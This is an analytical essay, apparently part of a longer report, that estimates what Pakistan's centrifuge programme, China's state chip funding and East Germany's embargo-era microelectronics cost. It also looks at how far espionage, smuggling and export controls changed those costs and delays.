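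A later plant gives a better check on the low figures. In *Pakistan's Growing Uranium Enrichment Program*, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian found that Pakistan's budget documents put the cost of a planned civilian enrichment plant at 14.2 billion rupees, or about $128 million. Almost 40 per cent of that was in foreign currency, presumably for goods from abroad. The total is about $40 million to $50 million in 1980 prices. Pakistan had spent only 11 per cent of the money by mid-2017, so the final cost may be different. Pakistan had also been building centrifuges for decades by then, and it is quite believable that its first plant, with all the mistakes of a first attempt, cost three or four times as much.

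### What the totals leave out

Khan's designs were the most valuable part of the programme and also the cheapest. They cost Pakistan almost nothing because Urenco's three countries had paid for the research. Designs alone were not enough, as the Soviets had also found when building their bomb, but Pakistan learned from them which parts to buy, and Khan knew which companies made those parts.

China provided Pakistan with a weapon design, although A. Q. Khan told Aaj News that his team had worked "without any foreign help". When Libya gave up its nuclear programme, it handed over drawings that it had bought from Khan's network. Experts recognised the warhead in them as a design that China had tested in 1966 and later provided to Pakistan. Notes found with the drawings appeared to record a year of teaching by Chinese specialists. Developing a similar design itself might have taken Pakistan years,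 and none of the totals include anything it may have given China in return.

Other countries may have helped pay for the programme. Perkovich writes that Pakistan asked Libya, and perhaps Saudi Arabia, to underwrite it, but doesn't say how much either paid. MERIP's *Pakistan's Nuclear Fix* (1986) reports that Pakistan obtained uranium from Niger, some of it through Libya. Gifts of this kind would reduce Pakistan's share of the programme's cost but not the total, and A. Q. Khan's figure for his laboratory's budget might leave them out.

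The largest omission is the Atomic Energy Commission's work. The Commission mined uranium ore and converted it at a separate plant into the gas that Kahuta needed to run. Its scientists also worked on weapon design. It built a small plant to extract plutonium and later, with Chinese assistance, a reactor to produce it. Strictly speaking, none of this is a centrifuge cost, but a uranium bomb required both the gas and the design work. The $450 million request covered the mine and the start of design work. The plutonium projects were a second route to a bomb and would add to the total for the whole programme.

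### What share of its wealth did Pakistan spend?

Pakistan's output averaged roughly $24 billion a year between 1976 and 1985, in the dollars of the time, and it spent around 6 per cent of that, or $1.4 billion, on defence. Spreading the estimates over those ten years gives:

| Estimate | Cost per year | Share of output | Share of defence spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $150 million for Kahuta | $15 million | 0.06% | About 1% |
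| A. Q. Khan's annual budget | $20 million to $25 million | 0.08–0.10% | 1.4–1.8% |
| $450 million for the wider project | $45 million | 0.19% | About 3% |

These are averages, so spending must have been higher in some years. The $450 million also looked larger to Bhutto than it does in the table, because it was about 4 per cent of Pakistan's output when he approved it in 1975.

The Manhattan Project cost about 0.9 per cent of one year's American output in total. Pakistan's project cost between 0.6 per cent of one year's output, counting only Kahuta, and 1.9 per cent, counting the wider project. Pakistan, a poor country at peace, therefore accepted about the same burden relative to its output as the richer United States did in wartime, although it spread the cost over more than twice as many years.

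In dollars, Kahuta cost 3 to 5 per cent as much as the three American enrichment plants of the 1940s, which cost $1,005 million, or about $4.7 billion in 1980 prices. The stolen designs account for some of the saving, but it is hard to say how much, because there were other reasons for the lower cost. The technology Pakistan copied was different, much newer and needed far less electricity, Pakistani wages were low, and Kahuta was a much smaller plant.

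The programme also put American aid to Pakistan at risk, a cost that appears in no budget. During the 1980s the United States gave Pakistan about $600 million a year in military and economic aid in return for its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. That was at least 24 times A. Q. Khan's stated annual budget. From 1986 the aid depended, at least on paper, on the US president certifying each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device.

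According to A. Q. Khan, Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto once suggested slowing high enrichment to keep American aid coming, but the United States ended the aid in 1990 while the plan was still under consideration. American and former Pakistani officials say that Pakistan did stop making weapons-grade uranium in 1991. However, it kept the centrifuges running at a lower level of enrichment, so it could make up the lost weapons-grade material fairly quickly.

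Pakistan's leaders thus gave up far more in aid than they seem to have spent on the centrifuges. They may not have expected to lose it, since the US government had overlooked the programme for most of a decade. Some of the aid would probably have ended anyway, because the Soviet army had left Afghanistan by then. But Pakistan did not dismantle Kahuta to get the rest back.

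## How much has China spent on chipmaking, and what has it obtained?

China's government put between $140 billion and $320 billion into its chip industry from 2014 to 2023. That is 0.10 to 0.23 per cent of the country's economic output in those years, a slightly larger share than Pakistan spent on its centrifuges. The money has helped to build a large memory-chip maker and a manufacturer that can produce fairly advanced processors in volume. China still can't make processors as good as the best foreign ones, and it has no working replacement for the Dutch machines that print them.

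### How the Big Fund works

China's industry ministry announced the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, on 14 October 2014, according to Global Trade Alert's *China*. State bodies put money into the fund, and its managers use the money to buy shares in chip companies. If a company does well, they can sell its shares and invest the proceeds in another. The company doesn't have to repay the money, which suits a business that may spend for years on a factory before it has anything to sell.

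The fund has raised capital three times. Taipei Times gives the amounts, and TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) describes what each phase was for:

| Phase | Year | Registered capital | Main aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | Chip factories, plus a broad spread of other chip companies |
| II | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Factories again, plus more of their suppliers |
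| III | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Equipment, materials, packaging and AI chips |
| **Total** | | **686.7 billion yuan** | |

The three phases of China's Big Fund total about $100 billion. The Finance Ministry is the largest shareholder in Phase III, with 17 per cent, followed by an arm of the China Development Bank with 10.5 per cent. Five big state banks hold about 6 per cent each. Investment firms owned by the governments of Shenzhen and Beijing also contributed, according to Gao (2024), in *Beijing answers Biden’s CHIPS Act with the $47.5 billion Big Fund III*.

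Some published versions of these figures are badly wrong. A timeline in *Semiconductors*, by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, lists Phase II as 2 trillion yuan and Phase III as 3.4 trillion, ten times the correct amounts. The euro equivalents beside them and the total on the same page are correct. Shilov's *China starts Big Fund III spending* puts Phase I's investments at about $100 billion, roughly five times its capital.

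### Why the fund's capital is not the cost

The 686.7 billion yuan is what shareholders have promised, and much of the latest phase may still be unspent. Phase III started operating on the last day of 2024, according to Shilov, with a first 93 billion yuan for makers of materials and factory equipment. DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* reported an initial 160 billion yuan a few days later, and then a separate AI fund of 60 billion. These sums seem to have gone mainly to the phase's own investment arms, which must then find companies to invest in. TrendForce gives prices for only two of their purchases, which together cost 750 million yuan, or 0.2 per cent of Phase III's capital. The arms have bought other stakes too, so they must have spent more, but it is hard to tell from outside how much more.

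Even the money that has reached companies isn't necessarily gone. Shilov cites a Bloomberg estimate that the fund managed about $45 billion of assets in mid-2024, when the first two phases had raised about $52 billion. If that estimate reflects market prices, the fund still held most of the money as shares.

One way to measure the subsidy in such an investment is to count only the return the state gives up. If the fund buys shares for 10 billion yuan that earn 4 per cent a year, and a private investor would have demanded 10 per cent, the subsidy is 600 million yuan a year. The full 10 billion is still evidence of what the state will pay, because the state could have lost all of it.

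However, the fund's capital leaves out a lot of state support. Chinese companies get tax relief, research grants, cheap loans from state banks, and land and electricity from local governments. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, notes that provinces and cities often compete to attract chip companies. When Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a maker of flash memory, registered a new $2.9 billion project in September 2025, state investors from Hubei province took part and the Big Fund did not.

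The city of Hefei has probably had the most success. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) began there in 2016, and state-owned capital from Hefei financed about 80 per cent of its first project, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China backs chipmakers as 'one team,' while Korean firms go it alone*. In July 2026 CXMT raised 57.92 billion yuan by listing its shares in Shanghai. City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash* points out that an investor like Hefei can reinvest its gains in new companies. If Hefei sells its stake at a profit, counting its original investment as a subsidy will overstate what the city gave up.

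New funds are still being set up. Feng (2026), in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*, reports that China Life, the country's largest insurer, is setting up one of nearly 5 billion yuan. Adding all these funds together would count some money twice. Shenzhen's contribution to Phase III, for example, is part of both the city's spending and the Big Fund's capital. The Big Fund also invests in smaller funds, whose announced totals include that money.

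### Estimating total state support

Researchers have tried to estimate China's total investment in chipmaking in two main ways. The first is to collect government announcements, but ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that this can't give even a rough total.

The second way to estimate the spending is to go through companies' accounts. The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* did this for 21 large chip companies around the world and found over $50 billion of government support between 2014 and 2018. Chinese companies received 86 per cent of the support that came as cheap equity, according to TechNode (2019). Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chip manufacturer, received support worth more than 40 per cent of its revenue.

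A newer OECD database, published in June 2026, puts subsidies to Chinese chip companies at nearly 10 per cent of their revenue in 2021 and 2022, compared with a global average of just over 2 per cent. These figures cover grants, tax relief and cheap loans but exclude state equity investment, which is all the Big Fund does. The OECD also warns that Chinese companies disclose less about their subsidies than they used to.

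The Chinese economists Zhu and Guo dispute this picture in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. They studied more than 5,300 listed companies and argue that profits and equity drive China's new industries more than cheap credit does. That may be right for solar panels or electric cars. But the state is one of the main suppliers of equity to the chip industry, so equity financing doesn't show that the industry manages without state help.

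A few sources give totals for the whole industry. CSIS (2026), by Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts direct support at $142 billion between 2014 and 2023. Tom's Hardware notes that Kennedy took the figure from a chart by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip industry's lobby. SIA's *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry* (2021) had already estimated well over $150 billion for a longer period, so the two figures aren't independent. Fortune (2017) reported a Chinese plan to spend $150 billion. The highest figure comes from a US congressional analysis summarised in Opportimes' *Semiconductor industry* (2023).

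| Source | Amount | Period | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fortune | $150 billion | 2015–25 | Aid that China reportedly planned |
| SIA | Well over $150 billion | 2014–30 | Past and expected investment |
| CSIS | $142 billion | 2014–23 | Direct support, without Phase III |
| Opportimes | $322 billion | To 2023 | Outlays, including about $150 billion that China had only announced |

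The CSIS figure is a reasonable low total and the congressional one a high total. Most of the gap between them is probably double counting. The high total includes a $150 billion announcement about the Big Fund and related spending, and any of that money China later paid out is probably counted again among the other outlays. Without the announcement, the high total falls to $172 billion, only about a fifth more than the low one. Total support from 2014 to 2023 was therefore more likely below $200 billion than near $300 billion, unless hidden local support is very large. Adding Phase III's capital would raise the range to about $190 billion to $370 billion, not counting any other support since 2023.

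China's economic output averaged about $14 trillion a year over the decade, so the state's support for chipmaking was worth between 1.0 and 2.3 per cent of one average year's output. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.9 per cent of a year's American output, and Pakistan's project cost between 0.6 and 1.9 per cent of a year's Pakistani output. These shares are surprisingly close for such different projects.

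But support on this scale isn't unusual for a country that wants a chip industry. The comparison Kennedy uses puts South Korea's support at $55 billion, or about 0.3 per cent of its output a year, three times China's share. South Korea was mostly helping a successful export industry, so a government may accept this kind of burden for ordinary commercial reasons, even if it doesn't think its survival is at stake.

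### How US controls changed the aim

In 2014 China mainly wanted a bigger share of a global industry. Its chip companies could buy almost any foreign equipment they could afford. Phase I invested in 75 projects at 23 companies, including SMIC.

From 2018 the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. In 2019 the United States restricted exports to Huawei, China's leading maker of telecommunications equipment. Phase II began that year and put more emphasis on suppliers, though its largest single investment was still $1.5 billion for SMIC. In October 2022 the United States extended its controls to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for all of China.

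China's official lists of "strategic emerging industries" changed in a similar way. The CSIS report shows that the 2012 list included chipmaking in general, the 2018 list added lithography equipment by name, and the 2023 list covered every technology involved in making chips. Kennedy argues that which technologies China tries to develop itself has depended heavily on whether other countries were willing to sell them to it.

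Phase III has moved furthest from building factories. By August 2026 its equipment arm had put 450 million yuan into a company that makes machines for stacking memory chips. Its packaging arm had bought 18 per cent of a company that joins several small chips into one package, a technique that can partly make up for not being able to make a better single chip. Its AI arm had invested in several chip designers. In June 2025 DIGITIMES reported that the fund planned to concentrate on lithography and chip-design software, two of China's worst shortages.

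Some later deals fit this plan less well. In March 2026 the fund backed Galbot, a maker of humanoid robots, in a $362 million deal. In June the fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder after SMIC bought out the other owners of a subsidiary (Cao 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). That was a share deal, so the larger stake doesn't mean the fund spent more on new factories.

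### What China could make by late 2026

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. SMIC is the only Chinese company that mass-produces processors in the 7-nanometre class, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Taiwan's TSMC reached that stage in 2018 and now offers 2-nanometre chips. Engineers who took apart a Huawei phone processor found that SMIC was fitting more transistors into the same area, but that the chip was still much less efficient than its foreign rivals (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

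Huawei's next processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, stacks its circuits in layers to get more from an old process. Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) repeats the company's claim that this raised density from about 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. These are Huawei's own measurements, reported in a state-run newspaper.

It is also unclear how many of SMIC's advanced chips work, because SMIC doesn't publish the yield (the share of usable chips on each silicon wafer) for its advanced processes. Without the newest lithography machines, it has to print some layers in several steps, and each step adds a chance of defects. SMIC used 97.3 per cent of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the chips worked.

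Chinese designers of AI chips are growing fast. Revenue at Cambricon, one of the largest, rose 108 per cent in the first half of 2026, to 6 billion yuan. Even so, in June 2026 Chinese technology executives told Bloomberg Intelligence that local chips made up only 30 per cent of their spending on AI processors, and that they expected this share to rise to 46 per cent over the next year. The rest goes to foreign chips, some of them smuggled. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei and Cambricon both depend on SMIC for domestic production, so a problem at SMIC would hold up much of the country's AI hardware.

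China has done better in memory. Its share of the world market for DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, rose from 0.6 to 5 per cent in four years, according to MERICS, and the Chinese company CXMT became the fourth-largest maker in 2025. Global Times' *China’s CXMT to invest 18b yuan in DRAM R&D and testing capacity* reports that CXMT now mass-produces recent types of memory for both computers and phones. From 2023 to 2025 the company spent 185.2 billion yuan on research, factories and equipment, more than Phase I's entire capital and about twice its own revenue, and lost 21.13 billion yuan.

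Chinese chipmaking tools have only just reached the country's factories. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the first Chinese production of an advanced type of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machine, the generation before ASML's newest. Huawei has financed lithography suppliers and pressed SMIC to use their tools, but the leading Chinese machine contains lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). China can't openly buy these lenses or yet make them itself, so such a machine would be hard to produce in large numbers.

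Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a state-backed toolmaker, says its simpler "dry" machines have helped to process more than 10 million wafers, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. That may well be true, but these machines are another step behind.

### Missed targets and corruption

The Chinese government's 2015 plan called for the country to supply 40 per cent of its own chips by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. A Hoover Institution study calls these targets unrealistic. Kennedy describes the whole drive as a "disruptive failure" at the leading edge, meaning that Chinese spending has disrupted the world industry but Chinese companies have not caught up with the best in it. He published this in March 2026, before the first domestic DUV machines went into production, but the gap in processors has not closed since.

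The authorities removed a former head of the Big Fund and investigated him for corruption. Gao also reports that China's leaders were frustrated by years of failing to replace American chips. Lizzi Lee writes in *China's Big Fund 3.0* that corruption scandals and poor investments troubled the fund's Phase II.

Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group linked to a leading state university, received the most support of the 21 companies in the OECD's study, then defaulted on its bonds in 2020. Smaller companies have failed too, including Jian Wen Lu Semiconductor, which had hoped to become a leading maker of 5G chips.

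No one has published a total for these losses. Some failures are normal when a government backs many companies without knowing which will succeed, much as the Manhattan Project paid for several ways to enrich uranium. But money that officials steal raises the cost of the programme without testing an idea.

### The secret lithography machine

ASML's newest machines print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength than DUV light and can draw finer circuits. Each costs about $250 million, and ASML says it has never sold one to a customer in China.

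In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV lithography machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The investigation, which Daily Sabah published as *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. They said a team of former ASML engineers had finished the prototype in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. It could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

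To make EUV light, ASML's machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into plasma at about 200,000°C. Mirrors focus the light, because glass would absorb it. The Chinese engineers had produced EUV light after making their machine many times larger than ASML's, which is already the size of a school bus. Their main problem was the optics. Zeiss takes months to make ASML's mirrors, and Chinese institutes had not made mirrors as good.

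The project got its knowledge largely by hiring people, including recently retired Chinese-born engineers from ASML. The sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus, and once inside he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. China's wider drive to recruit chip experts from abroad, which began in 2019, offered signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000, along with help to buy a home. Pakistan had got similar help from Khan, who brought home Urenco's designs and knowledge of its suppliers.

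The engineers salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the buyer. They also used restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled lithography parts while a camera filmed each desk, and those who succeeded got a bonus. Huawei coordinated companies and state institutes across the country, involving thousands of engineers.

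ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001 and needed nearly two decades and billions of euros to get from there to commercial chips in 2019. If China met its targets, it would go from prototype to working chips in three to five years. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, pointed out to Reuters that China has the advantage that someone else has already shown the method works. But making a first working chip is much easier than building a machine that can run all day in a factory, so meeting the targets wouldn't mean that China had matched ASML by 2030.

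The Reuters report rests on anonymous sources, though later evidence supports its broad outline. Asia Times notes that the Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, attacked the report without denying that the laboratory existed. iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) ("China is developing an advanced EUV lithography machine") reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date.

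Asia Times also describes two rival Chinese teams working on light sources. One, in Harbin, reportedly gets about 100 watts of EUV light, while ASML gets close to 600. More power lets a machine expose wafers faster. The other team, under the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, converted 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into EUV light, compared with a commercial standard of 5.5 per cent. In October 2026 a start-up showed a source with only 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that 90 per cent of the source's parts were Chinese and that it was still years from practical use.

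Neither China nor Reuters has given a budget for the EUV project, so we can only make a crude guess from known prices. If the project hired 100 veterans with bonuses of $700,000 each, the bonuses would total $70 million, less than a third of the price of one ASML machine. Salaries must cost far more. Chinese media report that more than 3,000 researchers work on lithography and two other kinds of chipmaking equipment. If we assume, without a source, that each is paid $100,000 a year, their salaries would total $1.8 billion over six years, before any equipment. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

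### Would China have spent the money anyway?

Many people think US export controls caused much of this spending. The Global Times argues that the controls spurred Chinese innovation, a view that suits the Chinese government because it wants them lifted. But some American researchers also see a connection. A March 2026 commentary listed under CSIS's *America's Semiconductor Edge* argues that allied controls encouraged China's drive to make its own chips.

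The Big Fund began in 2014, five years before the restrictions on Huawei and eight before the controls on the whole country. The 2015 plan already set a goal for Chinese companies to reach a leading international level in lithography, including EUV, by 2030, which is also the year that people close to the Shenzhen project now consider realistic for its first chips.

The amounts don't fit it well either. In 2017 Fortune described a plan to spend $150 billion between 2015 and 2025. Kennedy estimates that China actually spent $142 billion from 2014 to 2023. The two figures may not count the same things, and governments often announce more than they pay, so spending might have fallen short of the plan without the controls. Still, these totals show little sign of a large increase before 2024.

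The controls had a clearer effect on who buys Chinese products. SMIC had little reason to try an untested Chinese lithography machine while it could buy a better one from ASML, and Chinese AI companies had little reason to design around Huawei's chips while they could buy Nvidia's. When foreign supply became unreliable, these companies had to give domestic suppliers orders and a chance to improve. The Big Fund could not produce those orders merely by buying shares. SMIC can now raise its prices because some of its customers have no other supplier. This has moved part of the cost of building the industry from the state to Chinese buyers, and none of the subsidy totals include it.

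Phase III is the best evidence that the controls also raised the amount China spent. It is 69 per cent larger than Phase II, and China set it up less than two years after the controls of October 2022. But Phase II was 47 per cent larger than Phase I, and China's economy was growing throughout, so some increase was likely even without the controls.

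## How much have embargoes and export controls added to cost and delay?

Embargoes and export controls have made technology more expensive and slower to get, but only two cases give usable figures for the added cost. In July 2025, Chinese buyers paid about 50 per cent more than American ones for servers with smuggled AI chips. In the late 1980s, East Germany made its own memory chips, and one common type cost it about 15 times the international average. The delay is much harder to measure, and no case gives a firm figure for it.

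### Three ways to pay

The denial premium is the extra money a buyer spends, or the benefit he loses through delay, because others tried to withhold a good or capability. He may pay a smuggler more than the open-market price, make a substitute at home at greater cost, or get what he wants years later and lose whatever it would have earned or protected in the meantime.

Each of these options limits what the others can cost. Suppose that a machine sells for $1 million on the open market. Making a substitute would cost $6 million and take four years, and each year without the machine costs the buyer another $1 million. If he can't do without it, then

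highest price worth paying a smuggler = cost of the substitute + (years of waiting × cost of a year without it)

which comes to $10 million. But if several smugglers compete for his order, he may have to pay only $1.4 million. An outsider would then see a premium of 40 per cent, although the buyer would have accepted 900 per cent. A black-market price mostly measures how hard smuggling is, and gives only a lower limit on what the buyer would pay.

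Measuring delay requires a guess about when the state would have got the technology without the controls. The Soviet bloc's copies of IBM mainframes were about three years late, for example, but bad components and inexperienced programmers would have delayed them under free trade too.

### East Germany makes its own chips

In June 1977 East Germany's ruling party decided to develop microelectronics faster. *Wirtschaft der DDR* ("The economy of the GDR"), a German history, traces the decision to trouble with machine tools, until then a safe and lucrative export. Japanese firms had begun to sell computer-controlled tools, which cut parts much more precisely, and customers soon insisted on them. East Germany needed microprocessors to compete. According to Marotz (2021), in *On the way to world class*, a report to the party's Central Committee that year put the country up to nine years behind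 the world's leaders.

The East German leadership hoped to share the work with the Soviet Union and buy licences from Western companies. But the Soviet arms industry resisted close cooperation to protect its secrets, and CoCom tightened its restrictions on high technology from the mid-1970s. East Germany turned to smuggling and espionage, while Siemens, in West Germany, caught up with the Japanese and Americans partly by buying licences.

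The Stasi, the state security service, and a secretive branch of the trade ministry organised much of the buying. The Stasi's science and technology section had about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988, according to *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), a working paper that draws on the Stasi's database. Companies sent the Stasi lists of what they wanted. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of the optics and electronics combine Carl Zeiss Jena, asked for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip. One informant delivered manufacturing information in May 1988 and a sample in June. Another delivered the technology for the chip on 3 September.

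Nine days later Biermann presented the first East German 1-megabit chip to Erich Honecker, the country's leader. The September delivery must have come too late to help with that sample, though it may have helped with production. The West was already developing a 4-megabit chip.

The smugglers usually got the blueprints and samples they wanted, but they usually paid more than the world market price. *Wirtschaft der DDR* doesn't say how much more, but describes the lack of support from manufacturers as a far more serious problem. A company that bought a machine illegally could not ask the maker to install it, maintain it or supply spare parts. The mark-up therefore understates what the embargo cost, because a machine that stands idle for months also loses its owner money.

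The buyers also had to worry about fakes. In late 1983 the CIA began using business people who traded with the East to pass Soviet scientists false or incomplete technical papers, including microchip blueprints (Chronik der Mauer's *December 1983*). Even a few fakes would have forced the recipients to check genuine documents more carefully.

### What the chips cost

East Germany spent billions of marks on microelectronics between 1977 and 1989, according to Stasi-Mediathek, the online collection of the Stasi archive. That figure is too vague to compare with the other cases. For subsidies alone, the state had to spend more than 3 billion marks a year to support the use and export of its chips, because they cost several times as much as foreign ones, according to an East German economic analysis reprinted in the German journal Zwie-Gespräch (1995).

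That subsidy was roughly 1 per cent of East Germany's national income. Pakistan's centrifuge project took at most 0.2 per cent of output in an average year, so East Germany spent a several times larger share of its economy on a technology with mainly commercial uses. In 1988 Gerhard Schürer, the head of the planning commission, questioned the government's spending priorities. The official reply, which Chronik der Mauer reproduces, called a microelectronics industry "a strategic task of the first rank".

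The best-documented cost is for the 256-kilobit memory chip, a generation older than Biermann's. *Wirtschaft der DDR* puts its production cost in the late 1980s at 15 times the international average. A commonly quoted pair of figures, 534 East German marks against 5 to 7 Deutsche Marks in the West, roughly agrees with this once converted to the same currency. At about 4.4 East German marks to one Deutsche Mark, the rate planners used internally in the late 1980s, 534 marks is about 121 Deutsche Marks, or 17 to 24 times the Western cost.

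Most of this gap may come from the scale of production. An East German factory made about half a million of these chips, while economic production required about 120 million, or 240 times as many. Chipmakers commonly expect the cost of a chip to fall by 20 to 30 per cent each time their cumulative output doubles. A 240-fold difference in output is almost eight doublings, which alone would make each East German chip 6 to 17 times as expensive. This crude calculation suggests that even a well-run East German plant would have had very high costs.

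The embargo was partly to blame for the small scale of East Germany's chip production. East Germany made between 50 and 83 per cent of the electronic components it used, depending on the estimate, while West Germany made only 20 to 30 per cent of its own and imported the rest. A small country that can't trade has to make a bit of everything instead of making a few types of chip in large numbers. But East Germany also lacked the foreign currency to import chips freely, and the state chose to develop everything from the chip to the finished computer.

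### How far behind did the embargo keep it?

By 1989 East German industry was four years behind in components and industrial electronics, seven in computers and consumer electronics, and 13 in telecommunications equipment. *Globalisation, microelectronics, and the demise of the GDR*, a review of three histories of East German technology, gives similar figures for microelectronics: four or five years behind West Germany and seven or eight behind the United States. Semiconductor production had risen by almost 800 per cent in eight years, but output grew faster in the rest of the world, and East Germany's share of the market halved to 0.4 per cent during the 1980s.

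None of these lags measures the embargo's effect. The gap in components may even have narrowed while CoCom was tightening its rules, if the nine years in the 1977 report and the four years in 1989 are comparable. The review essay discusses other reasons why East Germany fell behind. After 1945 the Soviet Union took at least a third of the country's industrial capacity as reparations, along with thousands of specialists. Later it bought outdated East German machines that nobody in the West wanted, which left their makers with little reason to improve them. Olaf Klenke, one of the historians under review, thinks the main problem was exclusion from an increasingly international economy. The embargo contributed to that exclusion, but so did the planned economies' own trade monopolies and unconvertible currencies.

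Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of the Stasi's most capable spies, obtained restricted chip designs from the Japanese firm Toshiba. *Out of Sight*, an article about him, argues that even this did not matter, because East Germany still could not narrow the technology gap. But the designs may have helped anyway, since a country can fall further behind and still be better off than it would have been without them.

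### What stolen technology was worth

Glitz and Meyersson tried to measure that difference for all of East German industry. The Stasi logged each piece of technical information that its informants in the West sent home, with the date, the source and some keywords. The database has 189,725 entries from 2,968 informants. The two economists sorted the most common keywords into 16 industries, and about two-thirds of the items they could place concerned computers and electronics.

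They then compared the flow of information with total factor productivity, which is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In simplified form, they estimated

change in the productivity gap over the next three years = ρ × (items received in the past three years ÷ the industry's output) + other factors

where the gap is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. The other factors include patent applications, the size of the gap at the start, and anything constant about an industry or common to all industries in a given year. The working paper's main estimate of ρ is −0.049. An industry with an unusually large inflow (one standard deviation, or 1.4 more items per million euros of output) therefore saw its gap shrink by about 0.069, or roughly 7 per cent.

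This correlation could mislead, because the Stasi may have sent more spies into industries it already expected to catch up, or an inventive West German industry may have had more to steal. Glitz and Meyersson use two methods to address this. The first predicts each industry's inflow from the informants already in place in 1970, whom the Stasi could not have placed in response to later events, and gives an estimate of −0.066. The second uses informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they retired or lost their jobs, and gives −0.121. The second method fails if West German counterintelligence worked hardest in the fastest-moving industries, though Glitz and Meyersson found no sign that it did.

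They also checked whether East German spying seemed to affect the gap between West Germany and 18 other rich countries, which did not receive the information. They found no significant effect for 17 of them and a weak one for Luxembourg. This makes the main result less likely to be a statistical accident, though 16 industries in one country is still a small sample.

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) concludes that without espionage, East German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower relative to West Germany's at the end of the Cold War. That is more than double the figure in the earlier working paper, which was equivalent to about 6 per cent. Even the published figure is modest compared with the productivity gap between the two countries. According to the working paper, West German industry was 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in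 1989. In electronics it was 5.2 times as productive, and without espionage it would have been 6.6 times.

The benefit of Stasi espionage came mostly from a few very good reports. After 1980 the Stasi graded many items for quality, and the 2.8 per cent it marked "very valuable" had by far the largest effect per item. Espionage worked best where East Germany was already close behind, presumably because its engineers could understand what they received. Soviet engineers working on bomb plants and computers also had trouble using what they received when the industry around them was too weak.

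Spying also seems to have displaced research at home, a loss that espionage budgets don't include. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. For an industry with an unusually large inflow, the working paper's estimate implies a fall of about 0.16 applications per million euros of output, half the East German average. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, and an engineer who copies a foreign chip has nothing new to patent. But the result fits the historian Kristie Macrakis's argument that East Germany neglected its own innovation as it put more resources into stealing.

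The last head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service put its annual operating budget in the late 1980s at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million Deutsche Marks. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the benefit from espionage in 1988 was 7.3 billion Deutsche Marks, hundreds of times as much, but they urge caution in comparing the figures. The operating budget may well exclude salaries and the price of smuggled equipment, and it certainly excludes what factories spent to turn stolen documents into products.

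The study measures only the part of the embargo's losses that espionage recovered. Measuring the whole effect would require knowing how productive East Germany would have been if it could have bought Western machines and licences freely. Glitz and Meyersson tested whether stolen information helped more in industries that imported relatively little, where it might have replaced trade, and found no clear difference.

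### Could controls have stopped the centrifuge?

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that the basic centrifuge of the 1960s is simple enough for even developing countries to make. He disputes the assumption behind export controls on centrifuge parts, which is that most countries can't build the machines without foreign help. In a passage quoted by Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp describes a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, it would fit in a school cafeteria, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

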